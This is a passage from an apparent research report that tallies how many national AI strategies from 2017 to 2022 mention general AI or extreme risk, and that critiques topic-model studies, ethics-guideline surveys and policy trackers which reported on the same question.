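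| Country | Full-time researchers, share of population | General AI in the strategy? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.66% | no |
| United Kingdom | 0.44% | yes |
| UAE | 0.19% | no |
| India | 0.02% | yes |

These four countries show no pattern, though four are hardly enough to show one. The chart also counts researchers in all of science and technology, not the officials who write policy, and India's small share is still a lot of people. The UAE had a minister for AI with his own office, so it was better staffed for this subject than many larger countries. A lack of experts could still explain why a very small or poor state left the subject out of its strategy, but none of the three strategies that did so comes from such a state.

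The third explanation is that importing countries have little influence over the most advanced research. A government that can't affect what a laboratory in California builds may see no point in writing a policy about it. The UAE Government describes the United States and China as world leaders in research and admits that public spending on AI doesn't match private spending. Smart Nation Singapore wants to choose carefully where to build its own abilities and where to use "the advances made by others". NITI Aayog presents India's position as a "late-movers' advantage", because the country could adapt technology that others had paid to invent.

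This explanation is the most plausible of the three, but it is incomplete. Singapore and the UAE both expected to influence international rules for AI. Singapore's strategy mentions its seats on expert groups at the OECD and the European Commission, and the UAE had hosted more than 100 experts at a meeting on global AI governance in February 2018. Neither government thought it had to lead the world in research before expressing a view on how other countries should manage AI.

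The wish to attract foreign companies may matter more than any of these. The UAE planned a brand called "UAI" to bring in talent and business. SDAIA promised "the most welcoming legislation" for AI companies. Singapore's strategy ends with ten endorsements, seven of them from people at technology companies such as Microsoft, Alibaba and SenseTime. A document meant partly to attract AI companies is unlikely to discuss whether their products could lead to human extinction. This is an inference from the texts, though, and Britain's government mentioned AGI while also trying to attract investors.

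### Risks that cross borders

However, importing AI doesn't protect a country from its extreme risks. If an AI system escaped human control or helped someone start a pandemic, the damage would spread beyond the country that built the system. Citizens of countries without advanced laboratories have just as much to lose from such a disaster, even though their governments have less power to prevent it.

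Countries that import AI also control some of their own exposure, because they decide how far to rely on it and whether to keep people who can do the work without it. Singapore, for instance, wanted fully automated immigration clearance for all travellers. That isn't an extreme risk, but a government that automates many such services could gradually lose the ability to run them any other way. It can prevent this without any influence over foreign laboratories.

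These governments had already accepted the same reasoning about climate change. NITI Aayog cited India's role in climate diplomacy as a reason for India to lead an international AI laboratory, and the UAE Government used the IPCC as its model for an AI panel. Even countries with tiny emissions take part in the IPCC, because climate change affects them too.

Singapore's and the UAE's strategies already included plans for international cooperation, and could have mentioned extreme risk there in a sentence. The UAE's proposed panel could have studied the subject if the governments that joined it had wanted it to. The omission is easier to defend in a short text like Saudi Arabia's, because one could argue that a national strategy is a plan for domestic action and that a government should raise global dangers through its diplomats.

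## How many strategies mentioned general AI or extreme risk?

Results are available for the strategies of 13 of the 35 countries. Seven of the 13 mention general AI, and only Britain's mentions an extreme risk. The British government was also the only one that described general AI itself as a risk or promised to do anything about it.

The search covered the other 22 strategies only partly or not at all. Seven out of 13 is probably too high an estimate for them, mainly because of the rule for partly searched texts.

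### The tally

| Country | Year | Text searched | Kind of mention | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2017 | all | none | – |
| China | 2017 | all | ambition | 通用人工智能 ("general AI") |
| Germany | 2018 | part | definition and exclusion | "the same intellectual capabilities as humans" |
| India | 2018 | part | definition and ambition | "a long way off the emergence of General AI" |
| UAE | about 2018 | all | none | – |
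| Denmark | 2019 | part | exclusion | "that resembles human intelligence" |
| Estonia | 2019 | all | none | – |
| Russia | 2019 | all | ambition | "the creation of artificial general intelligence" |
| Singapore | 2019 | all | none | – |
| United States | 2019 | all | none | – |
| Norway | 2020 | part | definition only | "both 'strong' and 'weak' artificial intelligence" |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | all | none | – |
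| United Kingdom | 2021 | all | risk with a commitment to act | "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" |

The search covered only parts of the Spanish and Polish strategies. Those parts did not mention general AI or extreme risk, but the rest might, so neither country has a result. The search did not cover the strategies of Australia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Czechia, Egypt, Finland, France, Indonesia, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Mauritius, the Netherlands, South Korea, Sweden or Turkey.

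Tables of contents can't fill these gaps, because a strategy may discuss general AI without naming it in a heading. The table of contents in the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Action Plan* (2021) lists talent, national challenges and "responsible and inclusive AI", but not general AI. The UK Government's table of contents doesn't mention AGI either. Its closest headings are "The longer term" and "AI risk, safety, and long-term development".

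The four main results use the same denominator:

- Any mention of general AI or superintelligence: 7 of 13 (54%)
- Any statement of an extreme risk: 1 of 13 (8%)
- Any statement that general AI itself is a risk: 1 of 13 (8%)
- Any commitment to act on that risk: 1 of 13 (8%)

Some strategies contain more than one kind of mention. Three define general AI, two exclude it, and three treat it as a goal and propose research on it, although China's proposal is a single, ambiguous phrase. No strategy falls under "risk noted", and only one government warned about general AI.

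A more generous reading could raise the figures for risk. The closest calls for extreme risk were China's reference to "robot alienation" and the UAE's remark that actions are "still very much under human control". Counting both would bring that figure to 3 of 13. Russia's strategy links strong AI to unspecified "negative consequences", and counting that as calling general AI a risk would make the third result 2 of 13.

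### Why seven out of 13 is probably too high

All four partly searched strategies in the table mention general AI because a partly searched text was included only if a mention was found. This rule kept the German and Danish strategies in the table and excluded the Spanish and Polish ones, though their unsearched parts may contain a mention.

Counting Spain and Poland as having no mention would put the share of strategies that mentioned general AI or extreme risk at 7 of 15 (47%). This figure could be too low, since either government may have discussed general AI in a later chapter.

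Excluding all six partly searched texts leaves nine countries, and three of them (33%), Britain, China and Russia, mention general AI. This count is at least consistent across texts, but it has its own bias because short texts, such as Canada's 260 words, are easier to search in full and have less room to mention general AI.

Because the texts of 22 strategies are missing, the number that mention general AI could be anywhere from 7 of 35 (20%), if none of the missing texts do, to 29 of 35 (83%), if all of them do. The range for extreme risk is wider, from 1 to 27 of 35, because the unsearched chapters of the German, Indian, Danish and Norwegian texts could also contain a warning.

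### How the counting rules change the answer

Counting only adopted strategies excludes NITI Aayog's discussion paper for India. Six of the remaining 12 strategies mentioned general AI or extreme risk. Canada's budget text still counts because its government adopted it.

Adding research plans and commissioned reports has a larger effect, because several of them refer to general AI. The American research plan would very probably bring the total to 8 of 13, and the Estonian taskforce's report would bring it to 9 of 13. Adding Spain, through its research strategy, would make it 10 of 14. Adding France would make it 11 of 15, if Cédric Villani's aim of reproducing human cognition counts as a mention.

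But this version overstates the share, because Spain and France are counted only through documents that mention general AI or extreme risk. The count for extreme risk would remain at one country unless the American plan's section on "long-term AI safety" describes such a risk.

The last version is a keyword search with nobody reading the results. Suppose a researcher searches the English texts for "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "general AI", "strong AI" and "human-level AI". The search finds the British, Russian, Norwegian and Indian passages but misses three others:

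- Denmark's ministries described general AI in ordinary words.
- DigiChina translated the Chinese phrase as "common AI".
- The German Federal Government put quotation marks around "strong" in its definition, so the exact string "strong AI" doesn't appear there.

That gives 4 of 13, assuming no false matches such as "a strong AI ecosystem". Search software that ignores punctuation would also find the German passage, raising the count to 5. Searching the Chinese and Russian originals would add China but lose Russia, leaving the total unchanged. A search for the dictionary form of the Russian term would miss it because of the text's grammar and brackets.

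| Counting rule | Mentions general AI | Mentions extreme risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main tally | 7 of 13 (54%) | 1 of 13 |
| Adopted strategies only | 6 of 12 (50%) | 1 of 12 |
| Research plans and commissioned reports added | 10 of 14 (71%), or 11 of 15 with France | 1 of 14, possibly 2 |
| English keywords, nobody reading | 4 of 13 (31%) | 1 of 13 |

The result for extreme risk barely changes because it depends only on Britain, and a search for "catastrophic" finds the British passage. Searching only for "risk" would not work, because it would also return the German and Russian strategies.

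### Is there a trend by year or region?

The yearly results are too small to show a trend:

| Year | Strategies with a result | Mention general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | 1 |
| 2018 | 3 | 2 |
| 2019 | 5 | 2 |
| 2020 | 2 | 1 |
| 2021 | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 | 0 | – |

A different reading of one phrase in the Chinese plan would lower the 2017 figure from half to zero. The tally also covers too little of 2019, the busiest year. Fatima, Desouza and colleagues (2021), in *What explains governments interest in artificial intelligence*, counted 16 countries that released national plans that year, but the tally has results for only five.

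The only warning about extreme risk comes from the latest strategy, Britain's, which is also the only 2021 text with a result. The list dates five others to that year, those of Australia, Brazil, Chile, Egypt and Turkey. Results for any of them could support or undermine the idea that concern grew over time.

Among regions, Europe has the highest share apart from Russia, which is a group of one here:

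| Region | Strategies with a result | Mention general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, without Russia | 5 | 4 |
| Russia | 1 | 1 |
| East, South and Southeast Asia | 3 | 2 |
| Gulf states | 2 | 0 |
| North America | 2 | 0 |
| Latin America, Africa and Oceania | 0 | – |

The European result could easily be due to chance. If seven mentions were distributed at random among the 13 countries, the five European ones would get at least four about 18% of the time. The method also favoured Europe, because the European search began with governments that seemed likely to distinguish strong from weak AI. Adding Spain and Poland as countries without a mention would lower Europe's share to 4 of 7.

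The North American zero is no firmer. It comes from Canada's four paragraphs and an American order that left research priorities to another document.

### How well do the 35 represent other countries?

In *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Zable (2023) examined 68 countries and the European Union for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. By October 2022, 43 of the 69 had an AI strategy. They mainly investigated whether governments had consulted the public. They chose countries from different regions and income levels but acknowledge their sample doesn't represent the whole world.

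The 35 countries in the tally are not a subset of CIGI's 43. The tally includes Colombia, for instance, which Aaronson and Zable left out because its government had spread its policy over several documents. Stanford HAI's list of 62 strategies by December 2022 gives a better idea of the total. The 35 countries are a little over half that number, and the 13 results are about a fifth.

CIGI's counting rules would also change the tally. Aaronson and Zable treat the American research plan as the national strategy, which would very probably raise the number of strategies that mention general AI to 8 of 13. They keep India in the count because its "draft" serves as the official strategy.

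Part of their sample gives a rough check on the countries missing from the 35. They identified 18 governments that tried to involve citizens in their strategies. Fourteen are among the 35, and the others are Jordan, Malaysia, Peru and Uruguay. Only five of the 18 have a result in the tally: Germany, India, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The list of 35 also leans towards Europe, with 17 European countries besides Russia and only two African ones, Egypt and Mauritius. It includes most of the countries with large AI research communities, where officials had more chances to hear about general AI. Both features probably make mentions more common on the list than elsewhere, but this is a guess. Singapore's strategy doesn't mention the subject, even though the country has plenty of researchers.

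### How often did other themes appear?

The closest thing to a benchmark is a set of analyses of 34 national plans from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The plans total more than 1,700 pages, according to Brookings' *How different countries view artificial intelligence*. The underlying dataset comes from Fatima, Desouza and Dawson (2020), in *National strategic artificial intelligence plans*. They sorted the plans' contents into six themes with 37 narrower codes, and scored each plan 1 for a code that was present and 0 for one that was absent. A passing remark could therefore count as much as a chapter, as it does in the tally.

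A later paper, *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023), used slightly different categories and placed countries in a high, medium or low group for each.

| Category | Examples of what it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | sharing, privacy, security | privacy in the profile of all three groups |
| Algorithmic management | ethics, bias, transparency, trust | only 3 of 34 countries in the medium group |
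| AI governance | regulation, inequality, risks | regulation in all three groups, risks in two |
| Capacity development | research, education, start-ups | research funding and higher education in 34 of 34 plans |
| Industries | health care, farming, manufacturing | no plans for AI in defence or tourism |
| Public services | health care, transport, courts | health care in all three groups, courts in none |

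Brookings doesn't give a percentage for each theme, so the only clear comparison is with the themes found in all 34 plans: research funding, research across different sectors, higher education, and teaching in primary and secondary schools. The share was 7 of 13 for general AI and 1 of 13 for extreme risk.

Even findings that apply to all or none of the countries need some caution. Denford and colleagues list defence, tourism, immigration and courts among the topics mentioned in the plans, yet report that no country planned to use AI in any of these areas. This is probably because they put each country in the group it most resembled, so a group's profile may not fit every member. It's also hard to see how Canada's four paragraphs could be counted as covering school education, though Brookings may have used a different Canadian text.

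In his 2018 survey of 18 strategies, Dutton identified their top priorities, which is a stricter test than whether they mentioned a topic. Industrial use of AI was the top priority in 8, and scientific research was a top priority in 7. General AI wasn't the top priority in any of them, including Russia's.

None of the elements Brookings names is about general AI or extreme risk. The closest is "risks", under AI governance, but that element evidently includes ordinary problems. Denford and colleagues put China and Russia in the high group for governance, whose profile includes risks, yet the tally counts neither country's strategy as mentioning an extreme risk. The dangers Brookings found most often in the plans were AI system failures, algorithms that worsen inequality, and a lack of transparency.

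Brookings could hardly have included Britain's warning about AGI. Fatima and colleagues date their set of 34 plans to January 2020, twenty months before Britain published its strategy. The later Brookings analyses cover the same 34 countries and may well use the same texts.

The two lists have 26 countries in common, including every country with a result in the tally except Saudi Arabia. The search did not cover the strategies of Italy and France, which may be the most important gaps because Brookings rated their plans the broadest and second broadest of the 34. A broader plan has more places to mention general AI, so including these two could raise the tally's share.

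Brookings did not find a stable regional pattern, even with 34 plans and themes much more common than general AI or extreme risk. *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* reports that democracies paid more attention to ethics and governance than authoritarian states did. Brookings' *WEIRD AI* grouped the countries by factors including wealth, education and political system, and placed Russia among those whose plans contained little on AI governance. However, Denford and colleagues put Russia in the high group for the same theme.

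## What have text-analysis studies and policy trackers found?

Many studies have compared national AI strategies and AI ethics guidelines, but most used methods that would miss a brief mention of general AI or extreme risk. Their results therefore show little about how often governments raised either subject.

Two papers make direct claims about coverage of AGI, and both are wrong. Hagendorff (2019) wrote in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* that none of 21 ethics guidelines discussed the danger of AGI, but several do. Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* that none of the national documents they examined addressed AGI, but their list includes the Norwegian, Indian and Russian strategies, which do.

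### How a topic model works

Several of these comparisons rely on a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a theme of the texts. The most common version is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), published in 2003. Policy researchers like it because they don't have to read thousands of pages or decide in advance which themes to look for.

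An analysis with LDA usually goes like this:

1. The researchers remove punctuation, numbers and common words such as "the", and reduce the other words to a basic form, so that "risks" becomes "risk".
2. The software counts how often each word appears in each document and ignores the order. "People control machines" and "machines control people" become identical.
3. The researchers choose the number of topics.
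4. The software assigns every word in every document to one of the topics at random.
5. It then goes back over the words one at a time and reassigns each of them. It favours topics that are already common in the same document and topics that already contain many copies of the same word. It repeats this until the results settle down.
6. The researchers look at the most probable words in each topic and give the topic a name.

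In the fifth step, the probability that a word goes to a particular topic is proportional to:

(D + α) × (W + β) ÷ (T + Vβ)

D is the number of other words in the same document that are currently assigned to the topic. W is the number of other copies of the word assigned to that topic across all documents, and T is the topic's total number of words. V is the number of different words in the collection. The small constants α and β keep every probability above zero.

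The output is a list of words for each topic and each topic's share of each document. A strategy might be 60% education, 30% regulation and 10% transport.

### Why a sentence on AGI disappears

Britain's 2021 strategy has about 25,000 words, and AGI appears in five of its sentences. Topic-modelling software assigns a word to a topic partly by how common that topic is in the rest of the document, so it tends to place "AGI" under dominant topics such as skills or business. The word is too rare across the collection to form a topic of its own.

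Governments wrote far too little about general AI for it to form a separate topic. Suppose 54 strategies average 15,000 words each, or 810,000 in total, and seven of them each contain 100 words on general AI. Those 700 words are less than 0.1% of the collection. If the researchers asked for 15 topics of equal size, each would have 54,000 words, nearly 80 times as many as there are on general AI.

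If each of the 54 governments had written a 25-word sentence on general AI, those sentences would make up only 0.17% of the text. A topic model could therefore give much the same result whether all the strategies mentioned general AI or none did.

Preparing the text might also remove the relevant words before the model runs. Researchers who modelled 31 national strategies removed terms too common to distinguish one text from another, including "AI" itself. This is sensible for finding differences between countries, but it reduces "general AI" to "general" and "strong AI" to "strong".

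### What the topic models found

Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2023) at George Mason University used LDA on AI policies from 54 countries, counting the European Union as one. They published the *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report* with the Stimson Center. Besides the national plans, they included documents from ministries, agencies and commissions. They report 213 documents in their summary but 221 (54 national plans and 167 other texts) in their account of the method.

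LDA can produce different topics on each run because it starts at random. Singh and colleagues therefore built many models and kept the topics that the models had in common. This makes the results more reliable, but it probably makes rare subjects even less likely to appear in them, since small topics tend to be the least stable.

Their main conclusion is that no single grand strategy fits every country. Governments combine similar elements in different ways, and countries cluster partly by geography and history. The table compares five of the clusters with the tally's results.

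| Cluster | First five words of its topic | General AI mentioned in the tally | Not mentioned in the tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| British influence | discussion paper, deployment, startup, consideration, centre | India, United Kingdom | Canada, Singapore, UAE |
| Science and technology first movers | federal, workforce, dataset, domain, hardware | China | United States |
| European Union | programme, economic affairs, publication, organization, competence | Denmark | Estonia |
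| German–Swiss | federal, centre, mobility, programme, digitalization | Germany | – |
| Latin America and Spain | propose, productive, axis, seek, actor | Russia (partly in this cluster) | – |

The clusters don't separate governments that mentioned general AI from those that didn't. Britain wrote the only warning about AGI in the tally, but Britain's topic is start-ups and discussion papers.

Singh and colleagues treat the American research plans, which the tally leaves out, as the national strategy. The 2019 edition has headings on human-like AI and long-term safety, but neither subject appears among the top ten words of the American topic.

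Some of the leading words have little to do with AI policy. "Federal" mostly reflects how a country organises its government. "Axis" comes from machine translation of the Spanish *ejes*, which in these plans means roughly "objectives", so the Latin American plans cluster together partly because of how this word was translated.

A small topic can still appear in the results if a few governments use unusual words throughout their texts. Greece and Cyprus, for example, had their own topic, with words such as "electronic", "register" and "tourism". A subject that takes up only five sentences in one strategy and a single phrase in another will not appear as a separate topic.

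Singh and colleagues also recommend "a reality check" for media fears about sacrificing human rights or privacy to machine-led systems. Their topic model couldn't have measured how many governments feared extreme risk, so its results aren't evidence for or against such fears. David Bray of the Stimson Center addresses the subject more directly in the foreword, where he warns that it's risky to assume AI's goals match people's and describes alignment as unsolved for several kinds of neural network.

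### Typologies with fixed themes

The researchers who modelled the 31 strategies, which date from 2017 to 2021, also coded by hand the passages about what the state would do, and found 13 functions. Every strategy covered human capital, meaning education, training and the recruitment of talent. Ethics, research and regulation each appeared in 24, national security in eight and international cooperation in seven. Britain's strategy covered 11 of the 13 functions, more than any other.

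This method would miss most mentions of general AI, because they are definitions and don't describe something a government does. It would exclude the Norwegian and German passages. Britain's promise to work on catastrophic risks would count as a state function, but it would be coded under a broad heading such as national security or regulation, where a reader of the results couldn't recognise it.

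The researchers then combined both methods to sort the countries into three groups, called "development", "control" and "promotion". Here "control" refers to ethics, regulation, data and national security, not to loss of control over AI. In the topic model, it accounted for more than 70% of the Danish, Estonian and German texts. Britain, the United States and Saudi Arabia are in the "promotion" group.

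Antoine and Chalmers used a newer approach in *How countries write their AI futures*. They scored the latest national strategy from each of 56 countries on x.Machina, a platform they founded for mapping AI policy, on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring doesn't depend on particular keywords, so governments that use different vocabulary can still get similar scores.

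That would help in a search for mentions of general AI, since it could in principle find a passage like Denmark's, which describes the idea in ordinary words. But none of the eight themes is safety or extreme risk, so a warning about AGI could at most slightly change a country's score for ethics or regulation.

Antoine and Chalmers tested the common idea that countries follow an American, European or Chinese model of AI policy and found no such blocs. Britain and the United States share a cluster with Bangladesh and Brazil, China shares one with India and Japan, and Germany shares one with Saudi Arabia. The clusters don't show whether a strategy mentions general AI, since the German strategy in the tally does and the Saudi one doesn't.

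Antoine and Chalmers's comparison also covers a different period. The American text is an action plan from 2025, and they point out that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the country elsewhere on their map.

### Hagendorff's 21 ethics guidelines

Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, read the 21 guidelines himself and marked which issues each one covered. Privacy, accountability and fairness were the most common, each appearing in 17 guidelines. He wrote that the most striking omission was "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats", which none of the guidelines discussed.

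His sample contradicts him. The table shows three of the guidelines on his list, with his own word counts.

| Guideline | Words | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | 646 | planning against catastrophic or existential risks, and strict controls on AI that improves itself |
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | 441 | a commitment to make AGI safe, and concern about a race that leaves too little time for precautions |
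| Beijing AI Principles (2019) | 766 | support for continued research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence |

The sample also includes the White House's 2016 report on the future of AI, which discusses fears about superintelligent general AI but concludes that they should have little influence on current policy.

The statements on AGI and existential risk in all three texts in the table should have counted under Hagendorff's own marking rule. He generally counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph, and he ignored isolated mentions. But he made an exception for guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions, and all three texts fit that description.

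A slightly better defence of Hagendorff's claim rests on the word "malevolent", since a misaligned system need not be malevolent and none of the three texts describes an evil machine. But the claim also covers existential threats, and the Asilomar Principles explicitly mention existential risks.

His method could easily have found these passages, since he was reading fairly short documents. Most likely, he missed them because he wasn't looking for them. His table has no row for AGI or existential risk. He credits the OpenAI Charter with covering four issues, including safety, the common good and human oversight, but a reader could not tell from those labels that the charter is about AGI.

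Hagendorff suggested that the subject was missing because most of the guidelines came from people with a background in computer science, and that "real" experts found strong AI "rather absurd". This explanation is strange because the sample included a charter from a company trying to build AGI. Later warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have also weakened it.

These criticisms apply to the 2019 preprint. The search did not cover the 2020 journal version, in which Hagendorff may have corrected the claim.

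Even a correct version of the claim would show little about national strategies, because Hagendorff excluded documents about only one country, except for texts he took to represent the European Union, the United States and China.

### Two hundred guidelines sorted by time scale

*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) repeats Hagendorff's finding in its survey of earlier research, listing the lack of discussion of AGI safety and existential risk among the field's blind spots. It then reviews a much larger sample of 200 documents in six languages, from governments, companies, universities and other organisations.

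A team of ten people read and coded the 200 documents. One member then went through them all again to make the classifications consistent, and consulted the others about difficult cases. Unlike most of the studies here, this one had a category that named misaligned AGI and existential risk. That category was part of a classification called "impact scope", in which each document could belong to only one group.

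| Group | Examples of its concerns | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | discrimination, opaque algorithms, privacy, legal accountability | 47% |
| Long-term | sentient AI, misaligned AGI, superintelligence, existential risk | 2% |
| Short- and long-term | interference in democracy, autonomous weapons, job losses, sustainability, existential risk | 52% |

Corrêa and colleagues put the long-term share more precisely at 1.5%, or three documents. They say the long-term effects of AI seem to receive little attention, and suggest that the AI community may not consider these problems real or urgent, may have more pressing ones, or may not know about them.

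The 1.5% is the share of documents that are mainly about long-term problems and not also about short-term ones, so it doesn't show how many mention extreme risk. A guideline with one paragraph on privacy and another on existential risk belongs in the mixed group, along with guidelines that discuss only job losses and the environment. The number of documents that mention an extreme risk could be anywhere from about three to more than 100.

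The published percentages also don't show how many of the long-term concerns in government documents were about AI escaping control and how many were about schools. Governments produced 24% of all the documents, or 48, and 28% of the mixed group, or about 29. They apparently produced none of the three documents in the long-term group, two of which seem to have come from academic institutions and one from a non-profit. Roughly three in five government documents therefore expressed some long-term concern.

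A proper count would take fairly little work, because Corrêa and colleagues put their classifications online with an abstract and a link for each document. It could start with the mixed group.

Only 111 of the 200 documents included an attempt to define AI, which may have affected the tally. Germany, Denmark and Norway all mentioned general AI while explaining the technology, so guidelines without such an explanation lack one of the most likely places for a mention.

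### Does AGI appear in "none" of the official documents?

Koundouri and colleagues made the most direct claim about governments. They report in their abstract, as a key finding, that none of the countries they studied addressed AGI in its official AI documents. The countries were Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The study also covered documents from the European Union and other international organisations.

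At least three of the documents in Koundouri and colleagues' appendix contain passages on general AI: India's discussion paper of 2018, Russia's decree of 2019 and Norway's strategy of 2020. All of these passages are in the tally. Koundouri and colleagues link to English versions of all three documents, and a search for "general" would have found every passage.

They counted ten keywords: risk, trustworthiness, privacy, reliability, intellectual property, safe, secure, liability, ethic and explainable. Searching for these would not find mentions of AGI. They also identified the most frequent words in each document, but a term that appears in only a few sentences of a long strategy would not be among them.

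The counting method could detect a word used only about twice, so it would have picked up similarly rare mentions of AGI if the term had been on the list. The percentages for Norway are all close to multiples of 0.004%, which suggests a text of about 25,000 words, with each occurrence of a word adding 0.004%. "Reliability" is at 0.008%, so it appears about twice.

Russia is missing from the table of keyword frequencies, so the published count excludes the government with the firmest ambition to create general AI.

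Koundouri and colleagues give a narrower version of the claim in their conclusions, that the term AGI doesn't appear in any of the "official AI laws". India's discussion paper and Norway's strategy don't contradict this version because they aren't laws. Russia's text arguably does contradict it, because it's a presidential decree.

The paper infers that lawmakers may consider existing laws adequate for AGI, or may think special laws unnecessary until AGI exists. Either could be true of some lawmakers, but the inference is based on the mistaken premise that the policies don't mention AGI. Elsewhere, the paper lists the lack of a "comprehensive AGI law" as a gap in Russian policy, without mentioning that the Russian strategy calls for the creation of AGI.

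The paper also omits two of the most relevant texts. It leaves out Britain's 2021 strategy, which includes a warning about non-aligned AGI, and uses an action plan and a parliamentary bill from 2025 instead. For China, it uses recent rules on algorithms and generative AI rather than the 2017 development plan. Even an accurate search of these documents would therefore be a poor guide to what governments wrote between 2017 and 2022.

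The percentages for "risk" are also of little use for measuring attention to existential risk. The word makes up 0.742% of the British texts and 0.053% of the Norwegian strategy, but it could refer to a biased hiring tool as easily as to a catastrophe.

### Hand-coded strategies from Africa and elsewhere

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read every document in full, a method that could have detected discussion of extreme risk. They had considered a topic model but decided that their texts were too few and too varied. They studied 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026, and national strategies or policy frameworks from African countries and the African Union. They count twelve countries with strategies in the introduction but name thirteen later.

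They distinguished "proximate" safety from "structural" safety. Proximate safety covers current problems such as disinformation, surveillance and biased algorithms. Structural safety covers the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic accountability and human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals in conflict with human welfare.

All thirteen countries put a high emphasis on development. Their attention to safety varied much more:

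- High: Morocco and Nigeria
- Medium to high: Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda
- Medium: South Africa
- Low: Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia

Governments that discussed safety mostly meant immediate problems. Iluobe and Selvan found sustained engagement with structural safety "largely absent". Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing risks, and Kenya's includes concerns about job losses, the power of platforms and "data colonialism". Iluobe and Selvan write that Morocco has gone further than any other African country in emphasising the risks of advanced AI.

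This is the best available evidence on a region for which the tally has no results, but it can't substitute for them. It covers documents available in mid-2026, many of which came out after 2022. "Largely absent" is also compatible with a sentence or two on extreme risk, and the paper rates each country's attention to safety without listing the passages behind the rating. Egypt is the only one of the thirteen countries on the tally's list of 35. Its low rating makes a warning about extreme risk less likely but doesn't rule one out.

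Iluobe and Selvan reject the idea that safety is simply a luxury for richer countries. They argue that some AI harms have already reached Africa, and that big technology firms help decide which issues governments prioritize. They support the second claim with other research, because speeches and strategies can't show who influenced them.

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* covers far more countries, drawing on 74 national strategies, including updated editions, and three regional ones. The researchers derived their categories from the texts. They marked each category as present or absent in each strategy, much as Brookings did, and saved the passage that justified each mark.

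Support for AI research appeared in 71 of the 74 strategies and ethical use of AI in 68. Becoming a leader in AI was a goal in 59, human rights in only 23, and national security in 15. None of the reported categories is about general AI or extreme risk.

This result is more informative than a missing topic in a topic model because the researchers read the strategies in full. If a large share of the governments had made extreme risk a priority, a category for it would probably have emerged. But the researchers were looking for goals, approaches and principles, so they had no category for a definition like Norway's. Russia's instruction to create general AI would most naturally count as support for research, a category that includes almost every government.

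They also left out strategies that weren't available in English. The passages they saved could be useful to anyone searching for mentions of extreme risk, but they saved only passages that fitted at least one of their categories.

### What the trackers record

Many of these comparisons draw on the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, which has a page for each of about 70 countries covering laws, programmes and other initiatives as well as strategies. Singh and colleagues checked every document on those pages to exclude stubs and texts that weren't official policy. They also found many dead links, and had to get Chinese, Qatari and Russian documents from other sources.

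The missing documents matter because China and Russia are two of the three countries whose strategies are counted in the tally as expressing an ambition for general AI. The search did not cover the OECD database itself, so it can't show whether any of the database's labels refer to long-term risk.

The Future of Life Institute and the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) built a dashboard from the same database. The dashboard uses documents downloaded in February 2022 and shows how their topics vary by country and year (Yelizarova, 2022, *Global AI Policy*). Yelizarova warns that a country without a bubble on the map may still have AI policies that the OECD has not listed.

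*Characterizing AI Policy using Natural Language Processing* (Yelizarova, 2022) describes the unsupervised topic model behind the institute's dashboard. The model grouped words without a preset list of topics, and experts from the institute and PwC then reviewed the groups and agreed on names for them. Neither of Yelizarova's descriptions lists the resulting topics, so they don't show whether the dashboard tracks the extreme risks that the institute works on.

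The dashboard has an advantage over the other topic models because it analyses each document paragraph by paragraph, so a paragraph on AGI isn't outweighed by 25,000 words about skills and business. Britain's strategy was five months old when the documents were downloaded, and its passage on AI risk would have been a good test. But the model would have formed a separate topic only if other documents had contained similar paragraphs.

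The tool handles only English, and Yelizarova presents it as a way to get a "surface level understanding" of documents before reading them. It could help a researcher choose which strategies to read, but a country's strategy could still include a paragraph on AGI even if the tool finds no topic on it.

Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles, a project by the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng and his colleagues, collects and compares statements of AI principles. Corrêa and colleagues took 90 documents from it. The project's material comes from research institutes, non-profits and companies as well as governments, so it isn't a record of national strategies. The search did not cover the project's own site, so it can't show how the project classifies long-term risk.

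Zeng also leads the AGILE Index, which evaluates how countries govern AI. Its main report is *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The institutions behind it include the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and a Beijing laboratory for "superalignment", or keeping superintelligent systems in line with human values. The index doesn't necessarily measure extreme risk, though the institutions' names suggest an interest in it.

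The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which uses the AGILE framework, rates 40 countries on six "pillars", including "Existential Safety Preemption". The other five cover the general environment for AI safety, institutions, policy instruments, research and international participation. The main finding is that developed countries are generally better prepared.

This is the only tracker in the search with a main category named after existential risk. It can't show which governments mentioned the subject by 2022, because it rates countries' preparedness in 2025 and doesn't count passages in their strategies. A government could rate well because of research and institutions it set up after its strategy came out.

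*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries' readiness for risks from the most advanced AI, using public information about what governments, companies and researchers have done. Its indicators include a national AI safety institute, dedicated funding for safety research, and official reports on safety or risk.

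## Does a mention show concern, and does silence show its absence?

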